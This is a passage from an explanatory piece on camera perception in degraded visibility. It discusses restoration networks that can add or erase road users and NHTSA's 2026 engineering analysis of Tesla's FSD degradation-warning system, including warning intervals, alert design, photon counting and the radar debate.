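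A restoration network can also add objects that aren't there or remove ones that are. This is a particular risk with generative networks because their training rewards images that look real. In CycleGAN, the discriminator judges whether an image looks like one from a clean camera, so it can accept an image of an empty road even if the original showed a child there.

Suppose a detector's camera records 1,000 identical smears at the roadside, of which 900 are posts and 100 are pedestrians. A restoration network that always draws the most likely object turns all of them into sharp posts, including the 100 pedestrians. A network that draws a pedestrian at random 10% of the time does little better, because on average it keeps only 10 of the 100 pedestrians and draws 90 posts as pedestrians.

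A detector trained on blurred images could instead give every smear a pedestrian score of 0.1. By the rule in the section on adaptive thresholds, a system that treats a missed pedestrian as at least nine times as bad as a false alarm should keep those boxes. If a restoration model turns the smear into a sharp image of a post, the rest of the system has no sign that it might have been a pedestrian.

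The smears are an invented example, and none of the experiments above counted how often a generative network adds or erases road users. Restormer, which produced the horse and the false car, isn't generative, so the problem isn't limited to generative networks. One precaution is to run the detector on both versions of the image and keep the boxes from the original as well as those from the restored version. This would have preserved the correct detection of the cow in Pham's example, but the system would also have reported a horse in the same place.

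## Tesla's warning system for degraded cameras

Restoring an image takes time and can introduce new mistakes. If a car has a driver at the wheel, it can more simply warn the driver that the cameras have become unreliable and hand over control. This works only if a monitor detects the problem early enough for the driver to act. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating whether Tesla's monitor detects it early enough.

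Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla's cars used cameras and radar until mid-2021, when the company began moving to cameras alone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed a "degradation detection system" as part of the move and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. The alleged defect is in this system rather than in the object detector. NHTSA suspects that in poor visibility the system fails to recognise that the cameras' view is degraded and to warn the driver appropriately.

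### Nine crashes

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | A Tesla using FSD kills a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports the crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla begins developing an update to the monitor |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation of 2,410,002 vehicles |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, of 3,203,754 vehicles |
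| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 requests for information |

The Californian broadcaster KQED reported that the pedestrian was a 71-year-old woman. Her crash was one of four that prompted the preliminary evaluation, and the count has since risen to nine, with one death and one injury. The number of vehicles also grew, probably because the second stage added the 2025 and 2026 models.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare, dust or other airborne matter, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers during the first stage revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, where the monitor again detected nothing or warned the driver too late. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA doesn't say how many additional crashes there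 were, but it cites information from the manufacturer as the source for two of the nine crashes, and these may be the additional ones.

The detector and the monitor therefore failed together. Because both depend on the same cameras, their failures are more likely to coincide. Suppose the detector misses the car ahead in one dust cloud out of ten, and the monitor misses one dust cloud out of ten. Both would fail in one cloud out of a hundred if their failures were independent, but in one out of ten if the same clouds caused both to fail.

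Tesla told NHTSA that its update to the monitor "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had it been installed at the time. An alert half a second earlier could affect a crash without preventing it. *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an article on the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, takes the estimate as an admission that the update wouldn't have helped in the other six. That is a natural reading, but NHTSA hasn't published Tesla's analysis, so the reasons for leaving out those six are unknown. In March 2026 the agency also didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

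Nine crashes can't show how often the monitor fails. Dividing them by 3.2 million vehicles would be meaningless, because many owners rarely use FSD or rarely drive in fog. Crash records also omit drivers who received a good warning and took over. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, but calculating a failure rate would also require the distance driven in poor visibility. The estimate of three in nine is uncertain too. Even if the nine were a random sample of all such crashes, the true share could be anywhere between about 7% and 70%.

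### Why the count may be too low

To include a crash in this investigation, Tesla has to establish that visibility was poor and that FSD was on at some point between 15 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes in which FSD was on. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period.

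Poor visibility is probably the harder condition to establish. Suppose FSD is involved in 20 crashes in fog and the monitor detects the fog in eight. If Tesla searched its logs only for visibility alerts, it would find those eight and miss the other 12, and the monitor would appear to have a perfect record. NHTSA's definition avoids this error by including poor visibility that is identified only in a later review or a customer's complaint.

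Someone then has to watch the videos and read the complaints. Electrek (2026) reports that in a separate NHTSA investigation into traffic violations by FSD, Tesla said in January 2026 that it still had 8,313 records to review by hand and could manage about 300 a day, which would take nearly 28 days. Outsiders can't easily do the counting themselves because the public versions of crash reports leave out important details. Hill and Parkinson (2026) raise this problem about other Tesla crashes in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

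### Warning time

Most of the monitors in the earlier sections had to sort good images from bad ones, and their developers scored them by how many they sorted correctly. A driver also needs to know how soon the warning comes. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asks Tesla for four intervals, for each condition in which FSD hands over control and for each level of severity:

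| From | To |
|---|---|
| The obscurity first comes into view | The monitor recognises it |
| The monitor recognises it | FSD decides to stay on or switch off |
| The monitor first detects it | The driver receives an alert |
| The driver receives an alert | FSD switches off |

Together with the driver's reaction time, these intervals determine whether the car can stop. Suppose a stationary car stands in a dust cloud where the cameras can't detect it. The monitor needs 2 seconds to recognise the dust and alert the driver, the driver needs 2.5 seconds to react, and the car then slows by 7 m/s every second. During each step the car covers these distances:

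| Speed | Monitor | Driver | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 m/s (50 km/h) | 28 m | 35 m | 14 m | 77 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 40 m | 50 m | 29 m | 119 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 60 m | 75 m | 64 m | 199 m |

At the highest speed, an alert one second before impact comes when the obstacle is 30 m away, too late for the driver to reach the brake. The alert would still count as a success on a test that only measures whether the monitor detected the dust.

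NHTSA starts timing when the obscurity comes into view, not when the car enters it. A car travelling at 30 m/s takes nearly 7 seconds to reach a dust cloud visible from 200 m. If the monitor reacts only once dust surrounds the car, the driver loses those seconds of warning and may by then see no better than the cameras do.

Warnings for glare and fog are harder to time. Glare can begin within a few frames as a car rounds a bend, although software could partly predict it from the time, the car's heading and the sun's position. Fog may have no visible edge. If fog leaves 5% of an object's contrast at 100 m, it leaves 22% at 50 m and 74% at 10 m. The road just ahead looks almost normal when a distant car has nearly disappeared, so a monitor that relies on whole-frame statistics may react late.

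If FSD switches off as soon as it alerts the driver, nobody may be steering for a second or two, but the longer it stays on, the longer it drives with poor images. Slowing down would reduce both dangers, and NHTSA asks whether FSD brakes, slows or steers before it hands over control.

How much the car should slow depends on how far away its cameras can still detect objects. NHTSA therefore also requests the maximum distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Suppose fog cuts the detection distance to 50 m. With the same braking as before, a system that reacts in 1 second could stop within that distance from about 73 km/h. If the system had to rely on a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react, the limit would be about 51 km/h.

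Tesla must also list the conditions that the monitor can't recognise. This may be the most useful answer, since the monitor gives no alert in those conditions and the intervals don't exist. But a manufacturer can list only the failures it knows about. To find others, it would have to compare the monitor's output with people's judgments of visibility in recorded drives.

### Alerts that drivers notice

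A monitor can have a short recognition time and still raise many false alarms, so NHTSA requests counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases for two versions of Tesla's monitor, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. It also requests the cut-offs, the number of training examples with fog, glare and dust, and ten randomly chosen examples of each condition that triggers the monitor.

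Reducing false alarms can delay warnings. If a monitor running at 30 frames per second waits for 30 consecutive poor frames, a car moving at 30 m/s travels 30 m during that one-second wait. NHTSA asks about this trade-off, requiring Tesla to describe every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections or needless braking in poor visibility, and to say whether the monitor missed more real cases afterwards.

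In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A less intrusive alert may annoy drivers less when it is false, which could make them less likely to ignore it, but it is also easy to overlook. Without a chime, a driver looking out of the side window may not notice the alert until several seconds after the computer records it. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain the change and provide any tests of its effect on drivers.

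Drivers may also react more slowly if they expect FSD to handle poor visibility. NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than FSD has. In one, Musk replied to a post about FSD's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that FSD "can operate in all conditions". In another, Tesla wrote that FSD can drive in a whiteout.

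For each crash, Tesla has to report the time between the last visibility alert and the impact, along with the number and type of alerts during the drive. The time alone could mislead, because a driver who has already had fourteen alerts that evening may ignore the fifteenth, even if it comes 20 seconds before the crash.

### The photon-counting claim

On Tesla's April 2025 earnings call (transcribed in Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*), the Wells Fargo analyst Colin Langan asked how a camera-only system would deal with sun glare, fog and dust. Musk replied that glare doesn't blind the camera, because Tesla uses "direct photon count".

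Musk explained that cameras normally pass the sensor's measurements through an image signal processor, the chip or software that turns them into a picture for people. When the camera points near the sun, this processing washes out the picture and adds noise. Tesla bypasses the processor, which Musk said lets the car drive almost straight at the sun. He said the car probably does slightly better than the average person in fog, but he didn't mention dust.

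The idea is correct but limited. As the previous section explained, processing can't add information about the scene, but it can destroy some. Suppose a sensor records light on a scale from 0 to 4,095, and a car has a value of 3,900 and the bright road behind it 3,960. If the processor turns everything above 3,500 into pure white, the car disappears from the picture, but a network that receives the raw values can still detect it.

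Raw values can't distinguish a car from the road once the sensor has reached its maximum, because both then read 4,095. They also can't remove light that the lens or a dusty windscreen scatters across the image. If scattered sunlight adds 10,000 photons to every pixel, the count varies at random by about 100, which hides a car that differs from the road by only 50 photons per pixel, unless the software can average over many pixels. Fog and dust remove much of the contrast before the light reaches the camera.

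Tesla hasn't published measurements of how much glare photon counting can handle. NHTSA has asked for a technical description, the test results, and the hardware and software versions that use it. Tesla must also assess whether it would have improved detection in each crash. Even if photon counting works well, it would improve the images and not the monitor. FSD might need to warn drivers less often, but it would still need to recognise when the images are too degraded. A manufacturer with more confidence in its cameras might also loosen the monitor's cut-offs, and NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted them because of photon counting.

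### Cameras alone or cameras with radar

On the call, Musk's main argument for using cameras alone was cost. He said a Tesla costs perhaps a fifth or a quarter as much as a car from Waymo, Google's sister company, whose driverless taxis carry an expensive set of sensors. Tesla also makes far more cars, so a system that works with cameras could reach many more people. This argument is stronger against a full set of laser scanners than against one forward radar, which Tesla used to fit to ordinary cars.

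Musk has also compared the system with human drivers, who manage without radar. People drive in fog using only their eyes, but they usually notice that they can't see far and slow down. The comparison therefore supports relying on cameras alone only if the car can also recognise poor visibility, and NHTSA doubts that it can.

Critics point out that nearly all other companies developing self-driving cars use radar and laser sensors in addition to cameras, as Fortune (2024) reported when the investigation opened. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* argues that radar would detect obstacles beyond visual range and notes that Tesla switched off the radar in older cars.

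Radar works better than cameras in fog and glare, which supports the critics. Car radar typically uses waves about 4 mm long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, so they pass through fog with little loss, and sunlight doesn't affect them. Radar also directly measures the distance and relative speed of a vehicle ahead, the kind of obstacle FSD missed in the additional crashes. Laser scanners help less in fog, because fog scatters their light much as it scatters visible light.

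A radar could also give the monitor a check that it lacks with cameras alone. If the radar shows a car 80 m ahead and the detector has drawn no box there, the disagreement suggests that something is wrong with one of them.

Radar also has weaknesses. It locates objects less precisely than a camera does, and pedestrians return much weaker echoes than cars. Because bridges and signs can produce echoes that look like obstacles, many systems have ignored stationary objects. Given these weaknesses, it is uncertain whether radar would have prevented the death in Rimrock.

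Some people at Tesla seem to have agreed with the critics. According to Electrek, the company removed radar against the advice of its own engineers. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), 快科技's Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting, quotes Musk as conceding in private messages that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, though he maintained that no satisfactory radar was available.

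Tesla also gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. NHTSA has asked for the emails, test records and safety assessments behind it, and for any tests in poor visibility from before and after Tesla removed radar in 2021. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) interprets the request as aimed at the decision to remove radar. The document isn't public, and its title is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded.

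### Dirty lenses and the state of the investigation

The crashes concern glare, fog and dust in the air more than dirt on the lens. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car can't clear by means such as wipers. The investigation addresses dirt mainly in a question about a December 2024 software update, for which Tesla announced better camera cleaning. Electrek claims that moisture can condense between a Tesla camera's lens and its cover without the monitor detecting it, but this is not an NHTSA finding. Such a fault would be serious if common, since wipers can't reach the moisture and condensation greatly reduced recognition in the tests with glass plates.

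Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 requests were due on 12 August 2026, with a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. A week earlier, Tesla asked for more time on eight of them. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September. They include the requests about photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and reducing false alarms. The answers on warning intervals, detection distances and the monitor's error counts were still due in August.

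By early December 2026, no answers from Tesla were public. Tesla may have supplied them, since manufacturers can ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential. NHTSA had not announced a recall or the end of the investigation, nor had it found a defect in the cars. Just Auto notes that NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall, but the analysis can end without one. According to Electrek, NHTSA typically finishes within 18 months, which would mean a decision by about September 2027.
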